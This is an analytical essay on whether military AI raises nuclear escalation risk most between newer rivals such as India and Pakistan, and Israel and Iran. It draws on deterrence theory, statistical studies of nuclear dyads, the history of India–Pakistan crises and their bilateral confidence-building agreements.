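# AI and stability between newer nuclear rivals in South Asia and the Middle East

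## What is the claim, and which countries is it about?

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening nuclear retaliation. Chernavskikh and Palayer (2025) point out in *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* that all nine nuclear-armed states are investing in military artificial intelligence (AI). Some analysts argue that the combination of nuclear weapons and military AI is most dangerous where deterrence is recent or still forming, mainly between India and Pakistan and between Israel and Iran. They argue that such rivals have few agreed ways to signal their intentions and little trust that their weapons would survive a first strike, and that AI makes both problems worse.

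### Deterrence, stability and signals

A threat of retaliation deters an attack only if the retaliation could still happen afterward. A government that keeps its few bombs in one depot could lose them all in a single attack, and its enemy knows this. Such a government lacks a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack. States build this capability by putting missiles on submarines or trucks, hardening silos, and protecting nuclear command and control, meaning the people, procedures and communications through which leaders order or withhold nuclear use. Counterforce attacks target an opponent's nuclear forces or their command.

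*Dangerous Thresholds* (Morgan, Mueller, Medeiros and colleagues, 2008), a study from the American research organisation RAND, describes what happens when a nuclear state lacks a second-strike capability. A new nuclear state usually starts with a few weapons, perhaps unassembled, in a central store, and a limited warning system. In a crisis, its rival has a reason to destroy those weapons. The new state knows this and feels pressure to use them before it loses them. The rival knows about that pressure, which gives it another reason to strike first. If both states are new nuclear powers, each has a reason to destroy the other's weapons and fears losing its own.

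Strategic stability is the condition in which neither side feels pressed to strike first, even in a crisis, so this spiral never starts. Stable rivals may still fight if one of them decides that its core interests demand it, as Horowitz (2026) acknowledges in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*. Scholars disagree about the definition. Some of the definitions that *Strategic stability in a new era* (2025) collects are based on survivable second-strike forces, and another is based on predictability and resistance to sudden change. The choice matters for AI because a forged recording of a general doesn't change either side's forces, so it hardly affects stability in the first sense, though it plainly does in the second. Defining stability by the pressure to strike first covers both vulnerable forces and forged recordings, since leaders can feel that pressure for false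 reasons as well as true ones.

If two rival governments are confident that neither will start a nuclear war, each may feel freer to try a raid or an air strike. The political scientist Glenn Snyder set out this idea, known as the stability–instability paradox, in the 1960s. McClafferty (2026) observes in *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis* that writers often apply it to India and Pakistan. Conversely, states with vulnerable forces ought to avoid even small wars, because the losing side might reach for its nuclear weapons. New nuclear states should then be cautious. Morgan and colleagues doubt that they always are, because inexperienced leaders may overestimate what nuclear weapons deter and underestimate how unstable the balance is. The paradox therefore yields no simple prediction about AI. By this logic, software that made a rival's launchers easier to find would make small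 wars less attractive, but would make any war that did break out more dangerous.

Deterrence also depends on communication. Nuclear signalling is the use of words, alerts, tests or deployments to tell an opponent what one will do or where one's limits lie. It works when the receiver understands the signal as the sender meant it, and this shared understanding is called a signalling norm. In 1950, as United Nations forces drove into North Korea, Chinese leaders tried to convey that they would enter the war, but they did it too subtly. They did not realise that Washington had failed to understand, according to *Dangerous Thresholds*, and two more years of fighting followed.

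### Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation

RAND defines escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant. Thresholds are subjective, and the two sides may have different ones, which is why Morgan and colleagues distinguish three mechanisms of escalation.

In deliberate escalation, a government knowingly crosses a line because it expects to gain, as Germany did when it began unrestricted submarine warfare in the First World War. In inadvertent escalation, one side acts deliberately but does not expect its opponent to see the act as crossing a line. During NATO's 1995 air campaign in Bosnia, planners chose cruise missiles for one target for purely practical reasons, but Serbian leaders saw the missiles as a major escalation. Accidental escalation comes from an error, a malfunction or an unauthorised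 act. On 24 August 1940, a few German bombers hit London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin the next night, which contributed to the German decision to begin the Blitz.

South Asia has had an incident similar to the London case. On 9 March 2022 an Indian BrahMos cruise missile flew 124 kilometres into Pakistani airspace and crashed at Mian Channu. India blamed a technical malfunction. CISS, a Pakistani think tank that calls the launch "supposedly accidental", argues that the risk of misreading and retaliation would have been far greater if Pakistan's air defences had used AI to respond on their own. That is conjecture, since Pakistan did not have such defences. Pakistan did not fire back, so the incident shows only that an accident could have led to escalation.

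The three types call for different remedies. Threats can deter deliberate escalation but not inadvertent escalation, because the state does not realise that it is making a choice. It needs information about how its rival sees things, which confidence-building measures such as a hotline or advance notice of missile tests can provide. Preventing accidents requires reliable machines and well-trained operators. *Dangerous Thresholds* adds that these remedies can undermine one another: preparations meant to deter an enemy may make accidents more likely, while a confidence-building measure may suggest a reluctance to fight and so tempt the other side to escalate.

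Software can blur the line between accidental and deliberate attacks. If a warning system falsely reports an attack and a president who believes the report orders a real one, the order is deliberate but results from an accident. Deterrence is of little use here, since the president thinks the war has already begun.

The political scientists Mark Bell and Julia Macdonald sort nuclear crises by two variables: how strong the incentives are to use nuclear weapons first, and how well leaders can control escalation. According to McClafferty's summary, control requires reliable command, signals that the other side reads correctly, centralised decisions and enough warning time. Weak incentives produce the stability–instability pattern when control is good, but when it is poor, the danger is a slide into a nuclear war that neither side wants. Bell and Macdonald call the worst combination, strong incentives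 and poor control, a firestorm. AI could change either variable. Better tracking of missiles would strengthen the incentive to strike first, and faster or more opaque decisions would weaken control.

### Where AI comes in

States could use AI directly in their nuclear forces, for early warning, targeting or advice on launch, but how far they do so is secret. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) reports a working assumption that AI in nuclear command is used mainly for support, such as predicting maintenance needs, running training simulators and routine monitoring. Most of the argument about newer rivals therefore concerns AI outside nuclear forces.

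Five uses of AI matter here. Surveillance software sifts satellite images and other sensor data, and may pick out a mobile launcher that human analysts would miss. Decision-support systems gather and rank information or propose options for a human commander. Chernavskikh and Palayer worry that these systems will lead to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should cast doubt on it. Autonomous weapons and air defences can pick out or engage targets with little human involvement. AI can also help cyber attackers get into networks, possibly including those that carry nuclear warnings or orders. Synthetic media can put false evidence in front of leaders and crowds within minutes. The Irregular Warfare Center's *The Algorithm and the Bomb* puts disinformation first among the ways AI could start an unintended war.

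Some of this equipment is already in service in South Asia. Khan (2026) reports that India's conventional forces have automated air-defence networks, AI-assisted surveillance and counter-drone systems, and that India has tested loitering munitions, which circle an area until they find a target. Pakistan is also active in this area but has fewer resources.

These systems can change the risk of nuclear war even if they are not used in nuclear command. The most obvious way is through entanglement, in which conventional and nuclear forces share missiles, bases, satellites or command posts. India and Pakistan both have missiles that can carry either conventional or nuclear warheads, and India, Pakistan and Israel all have fighter aircraft that can deliver either. An attacker that uses AI to hunt conventional launchers may hit nuclear ones, or give the other side reason to think it has. This danger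 predates AI. In the 1980s, the political scientist Barry Posen warned that conventional NATO attacks on Soviet radars and submarines during a European war could have convinced Moscow that it was about to lose its ability to retaliate. Chernavskikh and Palayer think AI makes the problem worse, especially where it leads both sides to believe that such attacks will be more effective.

Another route is the loss of decision time. Missiles between neighbours arrive quickly, which leaves little time to judge a warning, and faster conventional operations shorten that time further. A third possibility does not depend on the technology working. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI-nuclear nexus* (2025), from a peace research institute in Stockholm, describes how a state that fears falling behind may adopt a riskier posture, such as launching its missiles on warning of an attack instead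 of waiting for it to land.

On the other hand, Horowitz points out that awareness of AI's faults may make military planners more careful about where they use it. He thinks much depends on how confident a state is in its second-strike capability, since a more confident state has less reason to take dangerous risks with AI in its nuclear forces. He also says the evidence for an empirical assessment does not yet exist, because the integration of AI into nuclear forces is at too early a stage.

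### How new are these rivals?

India and Pakistan form a nuclear dyad, two nuclear-armed states that deter each other. Both tested weapons in 1998, and Kristensen and Korda put their stockpiles in January 2026 at about 190 and 170 warheads. After 28 years, their nuclear rivalry is hard to call new. The Soviet Union first tested a bomb in 1949, and the Cuban missile crisis came thirteen years later, in 1962. Few people would have called the Soviet Union's nuclear rivalry with the United States new by 1977, when it was 28 years old.

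Morgan and colleagues offer a better measure of how new a nuclear power is than the number of years it has had the weapons. A state reaches what they call nuclear maturity when it has a survivable second-strike force with reliable warning, safeguards against unauthorised use, a professional corps of custodians, and leaders who understand the limits of nuclear weapons as well as their power. They think the United States and the Soviet Union probably reached it only some time after 1962. India and Pakistan are still developing some of these capabilities. India may have only just started to put a small number of warheads on a single submarine for occasional patrols, and Pakistan's sea-based weapons are still in development and testing. "Newer" is therefore a defensible description of their hardware, but it fits their experience less well. In May 2025 the two countries fought their most significant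 armed conflict in decades. Indian conventional strikes hit air and missile bases that analysts believe have nuclear missions, and according to Kristensen and Korda, both sides took deliberate steps to keep the fighting conventional.

Israel and Iran are a different case. Israel neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons, but Kristensen and Korda estimate that it has around 90 warheads. Its nuclear program is not new, since its reactor near Dimona first ran in the early 1960s. Iran is not among the nine nuclear-armed states, and nobody has shown that it ever had a bomb.

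It is hard to tell from outside how close Iran could now come to a nuclear weapon. Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear facilities in June 2025, and further strikes hit nuclear sites in the war that began on 28 February 2026 (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*). By mid-November 2026 Iran had not let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency back into any of the facilities bombed in June 2025. The inspectors also had not seen an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared to the agency in 2025 (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). Iran says that talks on monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat of attack, but that it has a "firm commitment" to resume its obligations when conditions allow (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring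 can't proceed*, 2026).

Israel and Iran are a potential nuclear dyad, not an existing one. They belong in this discussion only if "newer nuclear rivalry" includes pairs in which one side has the bomb and the other might acquire it. The dangers also differ from those between two nuclear-armed states, because Iran has no nuclear second-strike capability to lose. The risks are an attack to prevent an Iranian bomb, an Iranian decision to build one in response, or, at the extreme, Israeli nuclear use. Studying this pair can help us understand whether AI makes preventive attack easier, but not how AI affects two states that deter each other with nuclear weapons.

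SIPRI (2026), in the summary of its yearbook, counts six armed conflicts between states in 2025, and both pairs of rivals are on the list. Rivals already fighting each other are dangerous with or without AI, which complicates their use as cases. North Korea, which first tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, is a newer nuclear power than India or Pakistan and would make a useful check, though it lies outside the two regions.

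### Three claims in one

The idea that AI is destabilising South Asia is several years old; Topychkanov (2020), *Impact of AI on strategic stability and nuclear risk*, devoted a whole part to the region. Recent commentary is more urgent. APLN's *AI is Quietly Reshaping Nuclear Risk in South Asia* argues that short decision times, ambiguous cyberattacks and automation together raise the risk of accidental escalation, and Foreign Policy In Focus' *AI is raising nuclear risks in South Asia* says AI is shortening the time before a first strike. These statements could be true whatever effect AI has on stability between the United States and Russia. The claim that AI is most dangerous between newer rivals goes further because it compares them with older rivals. It combines three claims, each of which could be true even if the next is false.

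The weakest claim is that AI raises the danger in these regions. It compares the same rivalry with and without AI. Nobody can rerun a crisis, so the evidence has to be indirect. Records of a real crisis might show that an AI system changed what a leader believed, or how long the leader had to decide. Technical studies might show that software now finds launchers that older methods missed. In experiments, people who receive AI advice might choose harsher options than people who do not. The presence of AI in a conflict does not by itself show that AI made the conflict more dangerous. The absence of nuclear war since 1998 is only weak evidence against the claim, because a small yearly risk could double without anyone noticing.

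A stronger claim is that AI raises the danger more between newer nuclear rivals than between older ones. Newer rivals may well be more crisis-prone to begin with, but that would not show that AI adds more to their danger. The answer can also depend on how the increase is measured. If, to use invented numbers, the yearly chance of nuclear use is 1 in 100 for a newer pair and 1 in 1,000 for an older one, and AI doubles both, then the absolute increase is ten times as large for the newer pair, but the proportional increase is the same. Anyone who defends the claim has to say which of these increases they mean. They would also need evidence from both kinds of rivals, with similar systems in similar crises.

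The strongest version of the claim is that AI is worse for newer rivals because they lack signalling norms. But the danger could also come from their arsenals or geography. Chernavskikh and Palayer expect small arsenals, including India's and Pakistan's, to become more vulnerable to AI-assisted counterforce, while large and varied ones stay fairly safe. Short distances between rivals also matter, and they stay the same however long the rivalry lasts. Either factor could make AI more dangerous in South Asia even if India and Pakistan understood each other's signals perfectly.

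To isolate the effect of norms, one would want cases where only the norms differ. Researchers could compare the same pair of countries before and after they agree on a new practice, or run an experiment that gives only some players a shared code for signals. The United States and China could provide the opposite test, since norms may be missing there too but other conditions differ. Both have had nuclear weapons since the 1960s and an ocean separates them, yet Morgan and colleagues judged in 2008 that Chinese thinking about escalation was still at an early stage and could not tell how Beijing would signal in a crisis. If AI is dangerous because norms are missing, it should be dangerous for this pair too, and the age of a rivalry should matter only to the extent that it has given the two sides time to learn.

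## Are new nuclear rivals more prone to crises than old ones?

Scholars were debating whether nuclear rivals grow safer with age well before military AI became a concern. The best-known debate is between the political scientists Kenneth Waltz and Scott Sagan, who published a joint book on their disagreement in 1995. According to The National Interest's *Waltzing to Armageddon?*, Waltz thought major war would be practically impossible in a world of many nuclear powers, so "more may be better". Sagan answered that "more will be worse". He worried about the organisations that manage the weapons, whose officers may favour preventive war, leave their forces exposed to attack, or run them in ways that make accidents more likely, even if their government would prefer otherwise.

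If Waltz is right that nuclear weapons make leaders careful, a one-year-old rivalry should be about as safe as a fifty-year-old one. On Sagan's view, a new nuclear state has more opportunities to make mistakes. But Sagan had already written a book about near-accidents in the American arsenal, so he had little reason to think that time alone would prevent them. Later researchers have tested an intermediate idea, that new nuclear states start out reckless and learn to be more careful.

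### What the statistics support

Horowitz (2009), in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons and International Conflict*, studied militarised disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. Using several statistical models and some illustrative cases, he found that acquiring nuclear weapons makes a state significantly more likely to respond in kind when challenged, and makes other states more likely to respond in kind to its own challenges. The effect reverses as the years pass.

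This supports the premise fairly directly, but it doesn't quite show that new rivals have more crises. Reciprocation is about what happens after a challenge, so a new nuclear state could face fewer challenges and still reciprocate a larger share of them. Horowitz also measures how long each state has had nuclear weapons, not how long each pair of rivals has. By that measure, Israel would still be an old nuclear power on the day Iran tested a bomb, even though their nuclear rivalry would be new.

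Bell and Miller (2015), in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, examined the simpler question of whether having nuclear weapons changes how often states fight. They found that pairs of nuclear-armed states are not significantly less likely to go to war than other pairs, and are neither more nor less prone to conflict below the level of war. Earlier work had suggested that such pairs were about 2.7 million times less likely to fight wars, so the result depends heavily on the method. Horowitz could still be right, because if nuclear rivals clash more in their early years and less later, the two periods could cancel out in an average over all years.

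Bell and Miller found more low-level conflict, though not more war, between pairs of states where only one has nuclear weapons. They think this is because states expand their interests once they have the weapons. Sung Chul Jung, who analysed the years 1950 to 2000, argues that a state becomes a likely target of preventive attack as soon as it starts developing a bomb, because others can't be sure of its capability or intentions. Jung also argues that nuclear-armed states are especially likely to attack it. Iran has been in roughly that position. The worst period for Israel and Iran may therefore come before both have nuclear weapons, and a study of how nuclear dyads age would not cover it.

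Studies of direct clashes may also miss indirect conflict, such as fighting through armed groups or client states. Atwell and Logan (2026) argue in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb* that this omission explains why research on nuclear weapons and conflict has given mixed results. When they added an indicator for indirect conflict, they found that nuclear pairs are significantly more likely to engage in it. Rivals that seem to have calmed down may therefore just have shifted to fighting through proxies.

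### Better arsenals may bring more small wars

Nuclear rivals also acquire better weapons over time, which may push them towards conflict. Kroenig and Trager (2015) formalise the stability–instability paradox in a draft paper, *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*. In their model, two states each decide whether to start a conventional war. If either does, both simultaneously decide whether to use nuclear weapons. In the equilibrium they consider realistic, conventional war breaks out only if one state prefers it to the status quo and both prefer it to a nuclear first strike.

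Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state values the status quo at 0.4, a conventional war at 0.5, and a nuclear first strike at much less than either. It would choose the conventional war. Now suppose that its rival's arsenal is so exposed that a first strike would be worth 0.7. Once fighting began, the state would want to strike, the rival would expect this and launch too, and the resulting nuclear exchange would be worse for both than the status quo. Both governments can foresee this, so neither starts the conventional war. Protecting the arsenal would remove this deterrent and make smaller wars possible.

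Kroenig and Trager compared pairs of nuclear states between 1950 and 1992. They called a pair stable if each state could reliably deliver nuclear weapons to the other's homeland. Stable pairs had a militarised dispute in 10 percent of years and unstable pairs in 4 percent. The difference remained when they controlled for distance, trade, democracy and military power, and when they left out the main nuclear rivals. With the controls in place, they estimate that the probability of a dispute rises from 0.05 percent a year for unstable pairs to 0.5 percent for stable ones, which they report as a 952 percent increase. The 95 percent confidence interval for the 0.5 percent figure runs from less than one in a million to 3.4 percent. The dataset contains 46 disputes, a category that includes mere threats, and it ends six years before the Indian and Pakistani tests of 1998.

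If Kroenig and Trager are right, disputes should become more common as new rivals' arsenals mature. They concede that some models predict the opposite. Fear of nuclear escalation can hold back the side with the stronger army, which makes a challenge more attractive to the weaker side. Scholars often explain Pakistan's behaviour in Kashmir this way.

Bailo and Goldsmith (2021), in *No paradox here?*, tried to estimate how much conflict three rivalries would have had without nuclear weapons. For India and Pakistan, they built a stand-in from other pairs of countries, weighted to match as closely as possible the real pair's record of conflict before 1990, the year they take Pakistan to have become a nuclear state. Egypt and Israel make up 57 percent of the stand-in, Greece and Turkey 32 percent, and two Latin American pairs the rest. After 1990, the stand-in's level of conflict hardly changed,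 while conflict between India and Pakistan jumped.

Using the same method, Bailo and Goldsmith found no such jump elsewhere. Conflict between China and India stayed close to the estimate for a non-nuclear pair after 1988, the year they say India acquired the bomb. Conflict between North Korea and the United States was lower than the estimate after 2006, though they had only four years of data for that period. The jump between India and Pakistan reflects more frequent fighting and doesn't mean that the wars got bigger. The conflict scale gives every war with at least 1,000 deaths the same fatality score, and the results are averaged over five years. The wars of 1965 and 1971 killed more people than the Kargil War of 1999, but their averages are lower because quiet years preceded them.

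### Learning by being frightened

The political scientist Michael Cohen thinks nuclear states calm down because their leaders have experienced fear. *Fear and Learning in Tehran* (Cohen 2015) starts from laboratory experiments in which people who had seen frightening images, such as snakes or the September 11 attacks, took fewer risks afterwards than people who had not. The effect is strong only if people believe they have some control over the danger. Cohen argues that leaders in a nuclear crisis usually do believe this, so a leader who has expected nuclear war within hours or days will avoid anything that might lead to another such crisis. Reading about other people's crises doesn't have the same effect.

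He offers three main cases. After 1959, when Soviet missiles could first reliably reach the United States, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev threatened the West over Berlin and put missiles in Cuba. After the Cuban crisis of October 1962, he accepted the situation in Berlin and made concessions in talks on a nuclear test ban. "Of course I was scared," he said that December. In March 1969, Chinese troops ambushed Soviet forces on Zhenbao, a disputed island in a border river. Mao Zedong came to fear a Soviet nuclear strike and had senior leaders leave Beijing. China has not used force against Soviet or Russian positions since. The last case is Pervez Musharraf, Pakistan's military ruler, who according to Cohen "hardly slept" in late May 2002 for fear of nuclear war. Deaths in the Kashmir conflict had risen from 30 in 1988 to more than 4,500 in 2001, but then fell steadily, almost to their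 pre-1990 level by 2012.

*When Proliferation Causes Peace*, a later book by Cohen, describes the same pattern at greater length, in which the bomb emboldens a state at first and its behaviour moderates as its leaders learn the limits of nuclear threats. The timing is less regular than this suggests, because Cohen counts from different starting points. He counts from the missiles of 1959 for the Soviet Union, not from its first test, but from the first test in 1964 for China, and from 1990 for Pakistan, eight years before it tested a weapon. Counted from the first test in every case, the frightening crisis came after thirteen years for the Soviet Union, five for China and four for Pakistan.

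Musharraf's case also has the most obvious rival explanation. The United States was pressing him to rein in the militants after the September 11 attacks, in the same months that he was supposedly learning from fear. Cohen admits that the two are hard to separate, but replies that Pakistan gave Washington little, since it handed no militants over to India and later released many of those it had arrested. That answer is reasonable as far as 2002 goes, but on 30 December that year, seven months after his sleepless nights, Musharraf warned that if Indian troops took one step across the border, the result "would not be a conventional war". Yusuf and Zeb (2026), who report the remark in *A Quarter Century of Nuclear South Asia*, attribute it to grandstanding for a domestic audience after the danger had passed. They may be right, but the remark is hard to reconcile with the claim that fear had cured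 him of making nuclear threats.

Another difficulty with the theory is that if only personal experience teaches caution, caution should fade when the people who had that experience leave office. Cohen expects their successors to have been frightened too. But Musharraf resigned in 2008, and neither Narendra Modi nor Imran Khan, the prime ministers who faced each other in 2019, held national office in 2002.

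### From Kargil to Balakot

India and Pakistan had five militarised crises between their 1998 nuclear tests and 2025, so their history should show whether experience reduces the use of force. Most of the fighting has been over Kashmir, which is divided between them by a military boundary called the Line of Control.

| Crisis | What set it off | Force between the two states |
|---|---|---|
| Kargil, 1999 | Pakistani infiltrators occupied positions on the Indian side of the Line of Control | A short war with at least 1,000 deaths; India did not cross the line |
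| Stand-off, 2001–02 | Attacks on India's parliament and later on a bus and an army camp at Kaluchak | India mobilised nearly 800,000 troops but did not attack |
| Mumbai, 2008 | Ten gunmen from Pakistan attacked the city; 174 people died | None |
| Uri, 2016 | Militants killed 19 soldiers at an army camp | India announced raids across the Line of Control; Pakistan denied that they took place |
| Pulwama and Balakot, 2019 | A suicide bomber killed 40 Indian paramilitary police | India bombed undisputed Pakistani territory; Pakistan answered with air strikes and shot down an Indian jet |

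India and Pakistan appear to have learned from their crises up to 2008. According to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *The Indo-Pakistani Nuclear Confrontation*, the Kargil War began in May 1999 when shepherds came across the infiltrators. In 2001–02 India prepared to seize territory and called off a large commando raid. Pakistan tested three nuclear-capable missiles within four days in May 2002. After the Mumbai attack in 2008, by far the deadliest of the later attacks, neither government made a nuclear threat. When Indian jets strayed into Pakistani airspace that December, Pakistan publicly accepted the explanation that it was a mistake.

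India and Pakistan had a near miss in 2008, ten years after their nuclear tests and six years after the scare of 2002. On 28 November, while the attacks in Mumbai were still going on, Pakistan's president, Asif Zardari, took a call from a man who claimed to be the Indian foreign minister and threatened an imminent attack. Yusuf and Zeb write that the caller was an al-Qaeda operative in a Pakistani jail. Pakistan's military took extra measures to prepare for an Indian attack, and hours passed before the American secretary of state, Condoleezza Rice, confirmed that the call was a hoax.

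The trend reversed from 2016, as India began responding to smaller attacks with more force. India had used no force after the 2008 Mumbai attacks, in which 174 people died. After 19 people were killed at Uri in 2016, India said it sent soldiers across the Line of Control. In 2019 it became the first nuclear power to use air strikes against another's undisputed territory, and in May 2025 its missiles hit Pakistani air bases.

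The evidence better supports the view that Indian leaders learned they could use limited force safely than the view that a new generation had forgotten the lesson of 2002. In earlier crises the United States had opposed any military action, but in 2016 it hinted that India was within its rights. Pakistan denied that India's raid that year had taken place, which spared it from having to retaliate, but Yusuf and Zeb suspect that the denial also made India more confident that there was room for limited strikes. Modi campaigned on his handling of the 2019 crisis, and an analysis from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, suggests that he and Khan both probably thought they had managed past crises deftly. According to the Nautilus Institute's *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow*, India's appetite for risk has not decreased, although it has a clear interest in keeping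 any conflict non-nuclear.

The superpowers, by contrast, had their most dangerous years early, over Berlin and Cuba, and never again confronted each other so directly. One difference is who managed the crises. *Brokering Peace in Nuclear Environments*, a study of crises between regional nuclear powers, notes that every nuclear crisis of the Cold War involved at least one superpower. Washington and Moscow had no stronger power to appeal to, so they had to deal with each other. India and Pakistan exchanged no direct messages during the 2001–02 stand-off. Both spoke largely to Washington, hoping it would restrain the other. Two decades of crises therefore gave them much more practice in using an American go-between than in interpreting each other's actions.

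### Is it age, or something that comes with it?

Comparing the two rivalries can't settle whether age matters, because they differ in so many other ways. The Nautilus Institute paper notes that vast distances separate the United States from Russia, that the two have no direct territorial dispute, and that terrorism is not a chronic threat between them. India and Pakistan share a contested border, and militant attacks set off every crisis in the table except Kargil. They had also fought three wars before either had a usable bomb. Two such countries would probably have many crises however old their arsenals were.

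Statistics can't easily settle this question, because there are so few nuclear states. Waltz (1981), in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, counted seven in the first 35 years, including India and Israel, and there are nine today. Bailo and Goldsmith's data contain 44 nuclear pairs, but 25 of them had no conflict, and some, such as Britain and France, are allies. India and Pakistan account for under 2 percent of the yearly observations of nuclear pairs but, on a calculation from the data's averages, about a quarter of all the conflict. Any statistical finding about young nuclear rivals is therefore likely to depend heavily on this one pair. Adding thousands of non-nuclear pairs enlarges the sample, but pairs such as Tanzania and Turkey are a poor guide to how India and Pakistan would have behaved without the bomb.

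Wars between nuclear powers are rarer still. *Risking Nuclear Escalation*, a monograph from the Association of the United States Army, counted only two direct conflicts, the Sino-Soviet fighting of 1969 and Kargil. Both came within five years of the younger power's first test, which fits the idea that new rivals are dangerous. But the monograph predates May 2025, when India and Pakistan fought again, 27 years after their tests.

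It is better to compare each pair with itself over time, since distance and geography stay fixed. Conflict between the United States and the Soviet Union declined after the early 1960s. Conflict between China and the Soviet Union rose once both had the bomb and subsided after two decades. China and India had little conflict for years after 1988, but in 2020 twenty Indian soldiers died in a border clash. India and Pakistan used less force against each other for a decade and then more. Only two of these four pairs calmed down and stayed calm, which is too little evidence to establish that rivalries become calmer with age. The early years do seem risky, if Horowitz is right, but these cases do not show that India and Pakistan are dangerous because their rivalry is new.

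## Why do these rivals have so few agreed signals?

When a government moves missiles towards a border, it may be preparing an attack, trying to deter one or holding an exercise, and its neighbour sees the same trucks in each case. A signalling norm forms when both sides come to expect that such a move usually means the same thing. Repeated crises help, because each side can compare what its rival did with what happened next. Governments can also use private channels to explain a move in advance or ask about one afterwards, and can publish doctrine on when they would consider using nuclear weapons. Agreements can go further and fix what an act means. If two states have promised to announce their missile tests, each can treat an announced launch as a test and has reason to be alarmed if the other launches without notice.

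The United States and the Soviet Union became nuclear rivals in 1949 and took a long time to agree on signals. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a missile shot down an American U-2 reconnaissance aircraft over Cuba, and a mixture of direct and indirect messages led each government to misunderstand the other, according to Chatham House, a London research institute. In June 1963, the two governments agreed to set up a hotline. They did not sign the Incidents at Sea agreement until 1972, 23 years after their nuclear rivalry began. It barred their warships from aiming weapons at each other in mock attacks and gave them common signals for manoeuvres.

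India and Pakistan reached several comparable agreements sooner.

| Measure | United States and Soviet Union (years after 1949) | India and Pakistan (years after 1998) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct line | 1963 (14) | Army hotline predates the tests; line between foreign secretaries agreed in 2004 (6) |
| Duty to report nuclear accidents | 1971 (22) | 2007 (9) |
| Rules for warships that meet at sea | 1972 (23) | Minimum distance of three nautical miles agreed in 1991 (before the tests); no full incidents-at-sea agreement |
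| General notice of ballistic missile tests | 1988 (39) | 2005 (7) |
| Promise not to attack nuclear facilities | None | 1988 (before the tests) |

India and Pakistan had the superpowers' agreements to copy, and their relations were sometimes good. BASIC's *Crisis Prevention and Management in South Asia* (2024), which draws on unofficial talks that this British think tank held with Indian and Pakistani experts, points out that the 1988 pledge and a set of nuclear measures signed at Lahore in 1999 came when the two countries' leaders trusted each other. Progress slowed after 2007, and the only recent addition that BASIC mentions is a 2021 ceasefire along the Line of Control. Still, the two countries signed this much in nine years, so the newness of their rivalry alone doesn't explain why they have so few agreements.

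### What the agreements cover

The most useful channel is the hotline between India's and Pakistan's directors-general of military operations, the senior army officers who run operations on each side. It was out of use throughout the 2001–02 stand-off. The two officers spoke on 28 December 2008, a month after the Mumbai attacks, when the crisis was nearly over, and in May 2025 their successors used it to arrange the ceasefire. McClafferty, who interviewed 30 former officials and experts from both countries, found that the hotline's value is limited because each side suspects the other may use it to deceive them, and because the officers can't agree to stop fighting until their political leaders have decided to.

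In the 1990s, Ganguly and Greenwood noted that hotlines connected army headquarters and some local commanders, but not air force headquarters or political leaders. These gaps have hardly changed. In *Addressing Future Nuclear Crisis Scenarios in South Asia through a Responsibility-Based Approach*, Wheeler, Sooi and colleagues (2026) recommend new lines between the two leaders and between their national security advisers, and a military channel that covers air and sea. They also want the governments to finish setting up the line between foreign secretaries, 22 years after agreeing on it.

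Under the 1988 agreement, India and Pakistan promise not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and every January they exchange lists of their locations. The agreement has no verification measures, but the exchange itself has become a signal. On 1 January 2002, with both armies mobilised, the two governments swapped lists as usual, which Yusuf and Zeb call a vivid example of a reassuring nuclear gesture. The pledge does not cover air bases that have nuclear-capable weapons on or near them, so India did not break it in May 2025 when it struck the Nur Khan air base, close to Pakistan's nuclear command authority.

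The 2005 agreement requires at least three days' notice before a test of a surface-to-surface ballistic missile. It leaves out cruise missiles, which fly low and under power for most of their route, and newer hypersonic weapons. Under the 2007 agreement, each government must immediately report an accident with its own nuclear weapons that could spread radioactive fallout or start a nuclear war. Wheeler and colleagues would add a ban on cyberattacks against nuclear command systems and an agreement on managing incidents at sea. None of the existing agreements mentions AI, though analysts have proposed agreements that would.

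### Why six crises have not made the signals clearer

Pakistan prefers to keep its red lines vague. In January 2002 General Khalid Kidwai, who was in charge of its nuclear planning, told visiting Italian scientists that Pakistan might use nuclear weapons if India took a large part of its territory, destroyed a large part of its army or air force, strangled its economy, or destabilised it politically. He gave no figures for any of these conditions. Rakesh Sood, a former Indian diplomat writing for the Nautilus Institute, explains that Pakistan regards this ambiguity as a way to strengthen deterrence against an opponent with stronger conventional forces. If Pakistan announced that it would tolerate the loss of, hypothetically, 50 kilometres of territory, India would have reason to think it could safely take that much. Because the ambiguity is deliberate, there is no reason to expect Pakistan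 to abandon it as it gains experience as a nuclear power.

Particular statements can also be ambiguous. After the attack on tourists at Pahalgam in April 2025, India suspended the treaty that divides the waters of the Indus basin. Pakistan's National Security Committee promised to answer any diversion of its water "across the complete spectrum of National Power". In 2002, when an Indian minister talked of scrapping the same treaty, Pakistani officials had said that this would cross Kidwai's economic threshold. An Indian official who remembered that could have taken the 2025 wording for a nuclear threat. Yusuf, a former national security adviser of Pakistan, and Zeb see only a tangential nuclear reference in it and say that the crisis produced no significant nuclear signalling.

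Short distances add to the problem. Pakistan's Nasr missile has a range of 70 kilometres, and the country's doctrine gives nuclear weapons a role on the battlefield as well as against cities. India makes no distinction between tactical and strategic nuclear weapons, which Sood attributes to the region's dense population and the short time leaders would have to react. Pakistan might therefore fire one small nuclear weapon at advancing tanks as a last warning, and India might take it for the start of a full nuclear war.

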